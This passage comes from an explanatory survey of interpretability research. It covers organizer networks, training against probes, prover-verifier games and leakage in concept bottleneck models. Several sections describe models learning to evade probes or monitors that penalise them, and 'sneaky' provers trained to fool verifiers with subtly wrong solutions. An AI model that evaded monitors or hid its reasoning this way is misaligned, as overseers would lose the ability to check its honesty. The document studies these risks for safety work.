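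All of these methods treat legibility as likely to reduce capability. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) propose in *Are UFOs Real?* that pressure towards simpler representations might increase capability. They start from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network draws each picture by computing a colour for every point, so how strongly each hidden node responds at each point can also be shown as a picture.

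In the network that people bred to draw a butterfly, the hidden nodes produce simple, symmetrical pictures. An ordinary network trained to copy the butterfly draws nearly the same picture, but its hidden nodes produce irregular pictures full of fine detail. The idea is that the first kind of representation captures the butterfly's structure, which should help the network learn.

To encourage such representations, Sheppard and colleagues train a second network, a *unified factored organizer*, alongside the first. It compresses the first network's activations into a few numbers, often just two, and tries to reconstruct them. The reconstruction error becomes a penalty:

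L = L_task + λ L_reconstruction

The first network therefore gets a lower penalty if its activations follow patterns the organizer can reconstruct. It can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking its activations, because the method first rescales them to a standard size. The organizer learns only from the activations it already reconstructs best, so it doesn't adapt to the irregular ones.

In successful runs, the butterfly networks had more symmetrical nodes, and some nodes clearly showed the butterfly's main shape. But the results varied with the random starting point, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The researchers judged the improvement by eye.

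They measured capability in a different experiment, on division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, numbers start again from zero after 96, so 98 counts as 1. Since 2 × 49 = 98, 1 divided by 2 is 49. A small transformer trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems soon memorises that half, but may need many thousands more steps to solve the rest. This delayed success is called *grokking*. *Weight decay*, a regulariser that shrinks the weights, usually shortens the delay.

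The table shows how many training steps the transformer needed to get 99% of the unseen problems right. All the organizers in it worked on attention. Some compressed how one attention link varied across problems, and others compressed all the links in a layer for one problem.

| Training | Median steps | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay only | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay and organizer, one link across problems | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |
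| Weight decay and organizer, one layer per problem | 13,000 | 8 of 8 |
| The same, with a random organizer that never learns | 33,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Neither weight decay nor organizer | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Organizer only, one link across problems | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |
| Organizer only, one layer per problem | 16,000 | 8 of 8 |

The best speedups are about 12-fold with weight decay and 114-fold without it, counted in steps, which excludes the computation the organizer requires. The random organizer also gave a considerable speedup, so some of the benefit comes from having any narrow constraint rather than from a learned model of good structure. Organizers that worked on neurons instead of attention helped less, and one version without weight decay succeeded in only one of eight runs.

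The experiments don't yet support the claim that greater legibility makes models more capable, because none of them measured both. The butterfly networks looked more orderly but drew the picture slightly less accurately. The arithmetic networks learned faster, but nobody tested whether people found them easier to understand. Division modulo 97 is also an unusually good case for compression because it follows one exact rule, whereas a language model has to learn many exceptions. Sheppard and colleagues have not tried the method on large language models, and the version with the fastest results would need changes first, because it reserves a place in the organizer for every possible input.

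Regular structure isn't always legible. The network that learned to add numbers as on a clock face had very regular representations, but its method was far from obvious to the researchers who studied it.

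## Using interpretability tools inside the training loop

Concept layers, physical laws and sparsity all restrict a network in advance. A developer can also leave the network unrestricted and reward it for what an interpretability tool detects in its vectors. This might work for properties that are hard to build in, such as honesty, but it might also make the tool unreliable.

### A label and a reading

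The knee grader is trained to predict radiologists' scores for each finding. Because those scores come from outside the network, it can reduce its concept loss only by predicting them better, even if leakage adds other information. A sparsity penalty, by contrast, does not measure meaning at all.

A probe supplies a different kind of target. Suppose it estimates from a vector h the probability p(h) that the model is making a false claim, and training minimises

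L = L_task + λ p(h)

*Legibility pressure* is training that rewards a model for looking readable or benign to an interpretability tool. The penalty in this training doesn't depend on whether the model's claim is false.

### The case against training on a tool's readings

The objection is that training against an interpretability tool optimises a proxy. A probe for falsehood detects patterns that the network's vectors usually show when a claim is false, but it can't check the claim. Some weight changes that lower the probe's reading make false claims rarer, while others only change how the network encodes them. If training produces the second kind of change, the reading still falls, so the developer has no reason to look further.

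For example, suppose a model makes 100 false claims in a test and the probe catches 90. After training, the probe flags nine. The model may now make only ten false claims, with the probe still catching 90% of them, or it may still make 100, with the probe catching only 9%. The developer can't tell which from the number of flags.

In earlier experiments that *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* reviews, models penalised through a monitor learned to evade it.

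In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect very capable AI to be lethal. Yudkowsky argued that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned ones that are harder to detect. In 2025, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called this practice "the most forbidden technique" and argued that developers should train on a model's outputs and never on what an analysis of its workings reveals.

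The rule is meant to protect the developer's ability to check the model. Researchers keep test data out of training because a model's score on data it was trained on overstates its ability. A *held-out tool* is an interpretability method that developers keep out of training for the same reason. If they train only on a model's behaviour, its written reasoning may still reveal a bad motive. If they train on the reasoning too, they can still examine the internal vectors. If they also train on the vectors, they have nothing deeper left to examine.

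*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares using an interpretability tool in training to natural selection. The tool removes the bad behaviours it catches while further training produces new ones, so after many rounds the behaviours that remain are those it misses. The post would still allow the technique if the company ran its safety evaluations on a version of the model from before this training and made that version as widely available as the new one.

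We can conclude from this argument that a tool can fail in this way, but not how often it will. That depends on whether the behaviour or the encoding is easier to change through training, which may vary with the method.

### Choosing what an example teaches

In February 2026, Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* set out *intentional design*, a programme that aims to find out what a model would learn from each training example and let the developer choose which parts the model learns.

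The essay's example is a text that does basic maths in the voice of a pirate. Training on many such texts would make a model better at maths but also make it talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, the researchers use the features of a sparse autoencoder and compute for each feature

aᵢ = average over tokens of fᵢ (dᵢ · g)

Here fᵢ is how active the feature is at a token, dᵢ is its direction in the model's vectors, and g is the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to small changes in the vector. A value far from zero suggests that training on this text would affect that feature. The pirate text affects features for maths and pirate talk, but it also strengthens two that nobody meant to teach, one for encouraging language and one for transitional phrases beginning with "So".

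Goodfire reports that deleting the pirate direction from the update eventually fails, because training on the text still reinforces pirate talk and the model learns another way to produce it. The company's principle is therefore "not fighting backprop" (backprop calculates how each weight should change). Under this principle, developers should change what the training data reinforce instead of blocking the model's response to the data.

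*Anatomy of Post-Training*, also from Goodfire, describes four ways to do this. One is to steer the model towards the unwanted trait during training. Suppose 75% of the training answers are flattering, and the model normally flatters half the time. Ordinary training would push it towards 75%. If steering already makes it flatter 75% of the time during training, the data give it little reason to learn more flattery, and without the steering it should return to about half. A prompt that asks for flattery during training can have the same effect. Developers can also filter out the examples that teach the trait, or subtract a tool's score s for the trait from the reward r:

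r′ = r − λs

Suppose raters give a plain answer 4 points and an equally useful but flattering one 5. If the tool scores the flattery at 1 and λ is 1, both answers receive a reward of 4.

The researchers tested all four methods on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, after planting traits such as overconfidence in 5% of its training data. Steering, prompting and changing the reward reduced the traits fairly consistently, but removing individual tokens worked less well for traits that affect a whole answer.

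These methods create different amounts of legibility pressure. A model can't influence a tool that sorts the training texts before training starts. But subtracting a tool's score from the reward recreates the original problem if the tool reads the model being trained.

Intentional design also depends on knowing what the features mean. Critics argue that if developers block the features they understand, training will use the ones they don't. Goodfire acknowledges that features can change meaning during training, and that its current methods can shape only fairly simple behaviours. As an interpretability company, it has a commercial interest in the programme. But its founders consider the techniques immature and probably unsuitable for frontier models today, according to Nathan Labenz, who interviewed them for The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*.

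### Nanda's distinctions

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues that only experiments can settle whether to use interpretability tools in training. All training optimises an imperfect proxy, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason why this is acceptable for a model's behaviour but not for its internals. Training on internals might even make some goals easier to specify, such as behaving well for reasons other than being watched. Nanda also questions how much a ban on such training would protect, because researchers haven't yet built a lie detector that Nanda trusts.

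Nanda expects interventions to last longer when they choose among acceptable solutions than when they oppose what the task requires. An example is *concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. It removes an unwanted concept from the model's vectors during training. If the concept has direction d, of length 1, each vector h becomes

h′ = h − (h · d) d

If this method removed the finger direction from the network that recognised fish by the anglers' fingers, the network could still improve by learning the shape of a fish, which may be easier than finding a new way to represent fingers. But if the photographs were too blurred to show anything but hands, the network could improve only by representing fingers again, and the method would probably fail. Nanda, who worked on the method, says only that it seems to work somewhat.

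Nanda also distinguishes frozen probes from retrained ones. A network trained against a frozen probe may move the information elsewhere, but a new probe can probably find it afterwards. If the developer retrains the probe every 100 steps, the probe follows the information each time it moves. That probably makes the penalty more effective, but it also rewards the network for representing the information in a form no probe of that type can read.

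Critics mostly object that companies will adopt any technique that seems to reduce bad behaviour unless someone has already shown that it damages interpretability tools. Nanda thinks adoption is unlikely soon because changing a frontier training system is difficult and risky, while others reply that adding a probe would take an engineer a few days. This disagreement affects how urgent the experiments are, but it isn't a reason to avoid them.

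### Rewarding a model through a frozen copy

In *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire researchers trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to make fewer false claims. The model answered questions from a set of about 20,000, which covered subjects such as law, biology and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, picked out the factual claims in the answers and checked them with web searches. The researchers used its findings to train one probe to locate claims and another to estimate whether each was false.

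When the second probe flags a claim, the system prompts the model, in a separate context, to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections. These scores and checks that the text is readable and on topic determine the reward.

These reward probes read vectors from a frozen copy of the original model, not from the model being trained. The copy processes the text that the trained model wrote. If the trained model starts to represent falsehoods differently, the copy's vectors for the same text don't change, so the new encoding doesn't increase the reward. The trained model can still get an undeserved reward by writing something false that the original model represents as true.

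The frozen copy and its probes therefore act much like an ordinary reward model, a text-scoring network that developers already train against. Training doesn't directly reward the model for hiding information from the probes, so the method's success is weak evidence about whether penalties that depend on the trained model's own vectors would work.

The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the model's own answers becoming more accurate, 13 came from resolving the flagged claims themselves, and 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful. The system also generated 32 possible responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to choose among them.

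The untrained model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted, so much of the benefit didn't require training. Training added to this reduction, but a developer who read only the headline figure would overestimate what the model had learned.

Training barely changed the model's scores on ten standard tests, apart from a fall from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU. The model averaged 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it didn't simply avoid making claims. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, whereas having Gemini check everything would have cost an estimated $344,000.

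The reward probes also seem to have kept working after training. They selected successful corrections and retractions about equally often whether they ran on the frozen copy or the trained model. That comparison used a single run, and the researchers say more training might change the result. The monitoring caught only 56% of the false claims, and the model handled 42% of those badly.

### Training on toxicity probes

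The toxicity experiments mentioned earlier included a penalty on the live model and a less direct use of probes. All of them used Gemma 3 1B, a much smaller model.

In the less direct version, the original model wrote five responses to each prompt, and a probe ranked them using the original model's vectors. The model then learned to prefer the response the probe rated least toxic to the one it rated most toxic. As with Goodfire's frozen copy, the model couldn't improve the ranking by changing its own encoding. For comparison, the researchers trained another model on rankings from a classifier that read only the text.

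The table shows how well two sets of probes distinguished toxic responses from harmless ones after training. Neither set was used in the training. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Source of the rankings | Toxic responses (23% before training) | Probes from before training | Probes fitted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
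| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

In the other version, the model was trained to imitate toxic comments, with a penalty on vectors that a probe classified as toxic. The penalty therefore acted directly on the live model's encoding. It reduced toxic responses only from 38% to 35%, and probes still worked almost as well. The probes used in the penalty scored 0.942 to 0.958 and newly fitted probes scored 0.957 to 0.973, compared with 0.974 after the same training without the penalty.

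The researchers suggest that learning from a probe's rankings encourages the model to preserve the distinction the probe detects. Training on the text classifier (the table's first row) involved no interpretability tool, yet it damaged the probes most. Keeping a tool out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that it will still work afterwards. These results come from one run per condition, so the exact ordering could be partly chance.

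### Readable reasoning and its cost

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and overseers can read it. This text differs from a model's internal vectors, but researchers have measured the drawbacks of keeping the text readable and whether doing so helps people.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems, rewarding it only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many mistakes as they did with less optimised solutions, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

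The researchers then set up a game between a *prover*, which writes solutions, and a *verifier*, which judges whether they are right. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Their formal goal combines completeness, meaning that the prover's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them, and soundness, meaning that the verifier rejects wrong solutions, even from a prover trained to fool it.

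In each round, the researchers first train the verifier on solutions whose correctness they can check. They then train the prover in two roles, rewarding it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the sneaky role. The next verifier is also trained on the sneaky solutions, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round multiplied five by nine and got 36. One from the third round multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and got 75. That mistake is harder to notice because all the arithmetic is correct.

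By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as at the start. But the prover had gained only half as much accuracy as the model rewarded only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%.

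Another experiment by Kirchner and colleagues is closer to training on a probe. They rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the answer was right. With smaller verifiers, the prover eventually wrote convincing solutions that were mostly wrong. Retraining the verifier each round generally made it harder to fool, but people didn't become significantly better at judging the solutions. The human part was a pilot with design flaws, so it doesn't rule out a benefit.

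Known answers were therefore probably important to the game's success. They let the researchers reward solutions for being right as well as convincing, and correct the verifier when it was wrong. A developer who trains a model on a probe for factual claims can similarly use web searches to correct the probe, but has no comparable source of right answers for a probe for hidden motives.

The game also makes a solution easier to check without necessarily showing how the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately define legibility this way. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable proof, which might avoid the loss of accuracy. They also warn that pressure on the reasoning itself could make a model more likely to hide its intentions.

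Kim and Lee tried this division of labour with Llama 2 7B, an older open model. The solver was 57.0% accurate on new problems, and accuracy was 56.9% after a separate translator rewrote its solutions. A prover trained in the ordinary game was 22.3% accurate, though Kim and Lee note that this may also be because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

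A translation counted as faithful if it reached the same final answer as the original solution, and 99.8% did. A translator could meet this standard by inventing a different argument for the same answer. That argument would still help someone check the answer, but they would have to examine the solver to learn how it reached that answer.

### What to hold back and how to check for damage

A developer who trains on one tool's readings should keep a different kind of tool out of training and use it for testing. It should be a different kind because one change in the network could defeat many probes at once, even if they were fitted to different examples. Goodfire suggests training with tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, and saving slower tools for testing, such as language models that answer questions about another model's vectors. This separation is imperfect because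 many tools share assumptions about how networks represent information. The developer also shouldn't use the held-out tool to choose between training runs, since repeatedly picking the run with the best reading is another way of optimising for that reading.

It is also worth keeping a copy of the model from before this training, for comparison and in case the new version has to be abandoned. The model's working reasoning is worth leaving out of the training too. If users need a readable explanation, a separate translator can write it, so that the original reasoning isn't rewarded for looking good.

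The most informative check uses test cases whose right answers come from outside the model, such as claims someone has looked up. The developer measures what share of the false claims the tool flags before and after training. Counting flags isn't enough, as the example with nine flags showed.

The check should distinguish shifted scores from lost information. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff, used a probe to detect whether the model could derive an answer from its prompt. Originally, a score above zero meant that it could. After ten of the training runs, the average scores were between +22 and +27 for derivable answers and between +2 and +13 for underivable ones, so the original cutoff would classify a typical case of either kind as derivable. But the probe still usually scored derivable answers higher than underivable ones (0.92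 to 0.99 on the scale used for the toxicity probes), so a higher cutoff would fix most of the errors.

| Result on cases with known answers | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The old probe catches the same share of false claims | This probe is undamaged | Keep using it |
| The old probe ranks cases well but its cutoff fails | The scores have shifted | Set a new cutoff |
| The old probe fails but a newly fitted one works | The representation has moved | Replace the probe and stop training on the old one |
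| A newly fitted probe fails too | Probes of this kind can no longer read the property | Return to the earlier model |

The developer should run the same check on a model that had the same training without the tool's reward. The toxicity results and *Honesty Is a Race* both suggest that training without an interpretability tool can disturb a probe, so only damage beyond that level is evidence against using the tool's readings. The check is easiest for factual claims, which someone can look up. To test a probe that detects hidden motives, the developer would need a model whose motives they already knew, probably because they had planted them.

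## Testing whether a concept means what its label says

Testing a probe on cases with known answers can reveal that it has stopped working, because its readings become wrong. Leakage in a concept variable is harder to detect, because the variable can identify bone spurs correctly in every X-ray and still encode which clinic took the image.

### Odd or even from two concepts

A simple experiment uses handwritten digits. A model has to decide whether a digit is odd or even, but its concept layer has only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". Suppose all ten digits are equally common. True yes-or-no values settle the answer for 3s and 4s. The other eight digits are half odd and half even, so the model has to guess:

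0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × ½ = 0.6

Any accuracy reliably above 60% must come from information beyond the two concepts. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues got 59.6% with yes-or-no values and 64.2% with graded scores in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022). As in the soft bottlenecks described earlier, the label predictor can use differences between scores that all mean "no". For example, a 9 might score slightly higher than a 0 for "is a 4" because it looks more like a 4.

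The original experiment, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021), was more extreme. The concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the images. Both concepts were then false for every image, so accuracy at predicting odd or even from them should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The researchers had trained the concept predictor first, without the odd-or-even labels, so joint training couldn't explain the result.

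This happens because a graded score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it varies from image to image even when the answer is always "no". In this experiment, the score for "is a 4" partly followed the direction in which the images differ most (correlation −0.72). An image's position along that direction alone is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

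Even meaningless concepts can leak information about the image. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of possible images and used the side each image fell on as a concept. With 100 such concepts, a model told odd numbers from even ones with 92.4% accuracy using graded scores and 78.3% using yes-or-no values. Rounding the scores reduces the leakage, but enough arbitrary variables still carry much of the image's information, as with the random words that De Santis and colleagues tried. So if a model diagnoses Parkinson's disease accurately from its score for "increased tremor", a doctor can't conclude that tremor itself is a good predictor.

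In another test, the right answer depended on whether at least two of three independent facts were true, and the researchers left one fact off the concept list. Someone who knows only the other two can be right at most 75% of the time. A jointly trained model with variables for just those two was right more than 90% of the time, so the variables must have encoded the third fact as well. When the researchers added an unnamed variable to absorb this extra information, it didn't consistently represent the missing fact, and it sometimes contained information about the named ones.

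Lockhart and colleagues had more success when they ran the concept predictor many times with random neurons switched off, recorded a yes or no each time, and averaged the answers.

| Concept values | All ten digits (ceiling 60%) | No 3s or 4s (ceiling 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 59.6% | 50.5% |
| Graded scores | 64.2% | 67.3% |
| Average of many yes-or-no answers | 59.8% | 50.2% |

The average removed the leakage but still reflected uncertainty about the concept, which can be useful. In an artificial task where that uncertainty was a clue to the answer, averaging gave 95.2% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for a single yes or no. The tests were small, however, and none used photographs.

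### Where the concept predictor looks

A concept predictor can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) studied the bird classifier with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a variable. On photographs where the model had predicted the concepts correctly, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened with both joint and independent training.

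The labels probably encourage this, because every photograph of a species in this data set has the same concept labels. A network can therefore recognise the species from the whole bird and infer the leg colour, but it would get the colour wrong for a bird with unusual legs. Margeloiu and colleagues warn, however, that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks, so the maps are only suggestive evidence.

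Their experiment on knee X-rays is stronger evidence. They reduced the knee grader's concept layer from ten findings to one and repeated this for each finding. Models given the true value of the finding had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 of a grade. Jointly trained models, which had to predict the finding, had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to their 0.42 with all ten findings. Since they did better than the models given the true value, their single number must have contained information beyond the finding. Models trained independently or sequentially had errors of 0.56 to 0.79, much closer to those of the models given the true values.

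### Two kinds of leakage

Researchers define leakage using *mutual information*. I(A; B) is the average number of bits that knowing A reveals about B, and it is zero if the two are independent. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's variable for it, and Y the right answer. *Task leakage* means that the variable reveals more about the answer than the true concept does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

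*Inter-concept leakage* means that the variable reveals more about some other concept j than the true concept does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

Suppose the knee grader's variable for joint-space narrowing also encodes bone spurs. If a radiologist corrects the bone-spur value, the mistaken reading remains in the narrowing variable and can still affect the grade.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* turns task leakage into a score between 0 and 1. It divides the difference by H(Y), the total uncertainty about the answer, and counts negative results as zero:

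CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))

With ten equally common digits, the true answer to "is it a 3?" gives about 0.11 bits of information about whether the digit is odd, out of a possible 1 bit. If the model's graded score for the same question gives 0.25 bits, the task leakage is the difference, 0.14. The researchers use a similar measure for pairs of concepts and average each measure over the whole model.

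The two leakage scores can detect leakage that accuracy misses. In one comparison, two models of computer-generated shapes got essentially every concept and every answer right. When the researchers replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, one model's accuracy stayed at 100% and the other's fell to about 33%, because its label predictor relied on small differences between the predicted values. Both leakage scores were clearly higher for the second model.

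Replacing a model's predicted concepts with their true values is a useful test for leakage. If the label predictor can learn the task from the true concepts but does worse with them than expected, a simple concept bottleneck has leakage. But a model can pass this test and still leak. Across eight sets of experiments, the correlation between the task-leakage score and the accuracy lost through this replacement ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

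The score compares amounts of information and ignores their content, so errors can cancel out. Suppose a bone-spur variable misses some of what real spurs reveal about severity but gains an equal amount of information about severity by encoding the clinic. The score is then zero. The method also can't compare a concept vector with a yes-or-no label, because the bias in estimates of mutual information depends on the number of dimensions.

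### A measure that avoids the cancellation

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead measure how much the model's concept values add for someone who already knows the true ones:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

A developer can estimate this in four steps:

1. Collect examples with true concept labels, and run the model on them to get its own concept values.
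2. Train one classifier to predict the answer from the true labels alone, and another to predict it from the true labels and the model's values together.
3. Calibrate both classifiers, so that predictions with a stated probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time.
4. On new examples, compute −log₂ of the probability each classifier gives to the right answer. Average the results for each classifier, and subtract the average with the model's values from the average without them.

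If the classifier given only the labels always assigns the right answer a probability of 0.5, its average log loss is 1 bit. If the model's values raise that probability to 0.7, the average loss falls to 0.51 bits, so the leakage is about 0.49 bits.

The result depends on the classifiers. When Makonnen and colleagues built known amounts of leakage into artificial data, XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, gave the steadiest estimates. Some estimates were negative, though the true quantity can't be. Nearly all their tests used artificial data, so it's unclear how well the method works on real images.

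The measure also counts justified uncertainty as leakage. Suppose the sickest patients find it hardest to keep still, so their X-rays are blurred. A score of 0.5 for bone spurs would correctly indicate uncertainty, but that uncertainty would also help to predict the grade. A developer may want to keep such information, as Lockhart and colleagues did, but the measure can't distinguish it from a hidden trace of the clinic.

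An average also doesn't show which cases leakage affects. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, first train a decision tree on true yes-or-no concepts. The tree splits the examples into groups until the concepts no longer help. They then test whether the model's graded scores can split any group further. Suppose one group has 100 knees, half of them severe, and a cutoff of 0.95 on the bone-spur score divides it into two groups of 50, one 80% severe and the other 20%. The uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.72, so the score leaks about 0.28 bits in that group. A developer can allow graded scores only in groups where the concepts are insufficient and keep yes-or-no values elsewhere.

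*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests that take less work. The first shuffles the concept labels among the training examples, so that they no longer describe their images. A model that relies on what the concepts mean should then do no better than chance. The second compares accuracy using the model's own concept values with accuracy using the true ones. Using the true values raised accuracy for three designs, including a hard bottleneck, but sharply lowered it for a label-free bottleneck, which gets its concept scores from CLIP.

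Ordinary training rewards a variable for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) adds a regulariser that penalises this extra information, so that each variable keeps only what is relevant to its concept.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Removing leakage doesn't guarantee that a variable represents the right concept. The risk of a mismatch is greatest in *neuro-symbolic* models, in which a network detects concepts and logical rules derive the answer from them. These models usually learn from the right answers without concept labels. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies *reasoning shortcuts*, in which a model fits the training answers as well as possible using concepts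 that don't match the real ones.

One example is a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still makes the car stop whenever it should, so the training loss doesn't penalize the mistake. But if someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance won't stop for a pedestrian that the network classifies as a red light.

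The researchers prove a formula for the number of shortcuts in such a task. It assumes that the true concepts determine the answer and that the input contains enough information to recover them. Let g be the real situation, α(g) the concepts the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into an answer. The formula counts every α for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every situation g in the training data

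The car example has four situations: an empty road with no red light, a red light only, a pedestrian only, and both. In the first, the network must report neither, because the car should go. In each of the other three, it can report a red light, a pedestrian or both, and the car will stop. That allows 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 sets of reports, only one of which is correct. The other 26 are shortcuts, including one that swaps pedestrians and red lights throughout.

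Marconato and colleagues analyse several remedies. The table applies them to the car.

| Remedy | Effect on the network | Sets of reports that remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the decision to stop or go has to be right | 27 |
| Reconstruction | It must report enough to tell the four situations apart | 6 |
| A second task | The same concepts must also work for an ambulance that stops only for pedestrians | 4 |
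| Labels for pedestrians | It must report pedestrians correctly | 4 |
| Separate detectors | Each detector can respond only to its own object | 1 |

With either the second task or the pedestrian labels, the network can still be wrong about the traffic light when a pedestrian is present. Labels for both concepts in all four situations would remove every shortcut. In the table, separate detectors also remove every shortcut, but it is hard to guarantee that they stay separate when a single photograph contains both objects. They suit tasks such as adding two digits from separate images.

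The researchers found no remedy that works widely. Finding effective remedies that need few labels is still an open problem, according to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025). The paper also discusses using several models together to make shortcuts easier to notice. If two models give the same answers but predict different concepts, at least one must be using a shortcut.

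Concept bottlenecks that learn their label predictor can have a related fault, as in the even-number model that swapped "zero" and "one". *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes RSBench, a set of test tasks with procedures for formally verifying whether shortcuts are possible.

A network can answer accurately while using a reasoning shortcut, just as a pruned circuit can answer accurately while misdescribing the full model. A tester therefore needs examples with true concept labels, including some where one concept appears without the other, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of a green light. If pedestrians appeared only at red lights, a network that confused pedestrians with red lights would still pass the test.

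### The case for benign leakage

Most researchers treat leakage as a fault to remove. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this is a mistake when the concept list is incomplete, because the model then needs other information to be accurate. In this view, leakage is *benign* if it fills the gaps in the concept list without making corrections ineffective.

The definition divides the representation of each concept into C̄ᵢ, the part that an intervention changes, and a remainder Rᵢ. All the remainders together are R. The first condition is *sufficiency*:

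I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The remainder must contain whatever the input X reveals about the answer beyond the true concepts C. The other condition is *localisation*:

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

The subscript −i means all concepts except i. The condition requires C̄ᵢ to add as much information about the answer to the rest of the representation as the true concept adds to the other true concepts. If the rest of the representation duplicated the information about bone spurs, the bone-spur value would add almost nothing, and a radiologist's correction to it might not change the label predictor's output.

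To encourage both properties, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a third term to the usual loss:

L = L_Y + λ_C L_C + λ_int L_int

L_int is the error in the answer after every named concept has its true value. If interventions change only the named part and the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest value this term can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so training can't change it. Training can therefore lower this minimum only by making the remainder more informative about what the concepts leave out, which leads to sufficiency.

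The loss doesn't guarantee localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using the true concepts where they are supplied is simpler than encoding them again elsewhere. In an experiment that supports this, an ordinary network was trained with L_int but no concept loss, and certain neurons were set to the true concept values during training. When the network later computed those neurons' values itself, they ranked examples with the matching concept above examples without it 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

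The main test used the 200 bird species but only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. The strict model was an independently trained bottleneck, and the hybrid also had 500 unnamed units. The last row compares each model's five largest weights for each species with those of a strict model. For the strict column, the comparison is with a second strict model trained from a different random start.

| | Strict model | Hybrid trained with L_int |
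|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concepts ranked correctly (guessing gives 50%) | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| Average number of the five largest weights in common | 4.45 | 4.31 |

Without L_int, the hybrid shared an average of only 2.01 of the five largest weights with the strict model, and correcting its concepts didn't improve its answers. With L_int, corrections raised its accuracy considerably. The general pattern held on four other data sets. One of these had only about 20 photographs per class, so the researcher also tested a version that switched off a random 75% of the unnamed units during training, to make them less likely to memorise images.

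### What the unnamed units could contain

These results are good evidence that leakage doesn't always make corrections useless. They also show that the hybrid uses its named concepts in much the same way as the strict model. But none of the three measurements in the table shows what the 500 unnamed units contain or how much they contribute to a particular answer.

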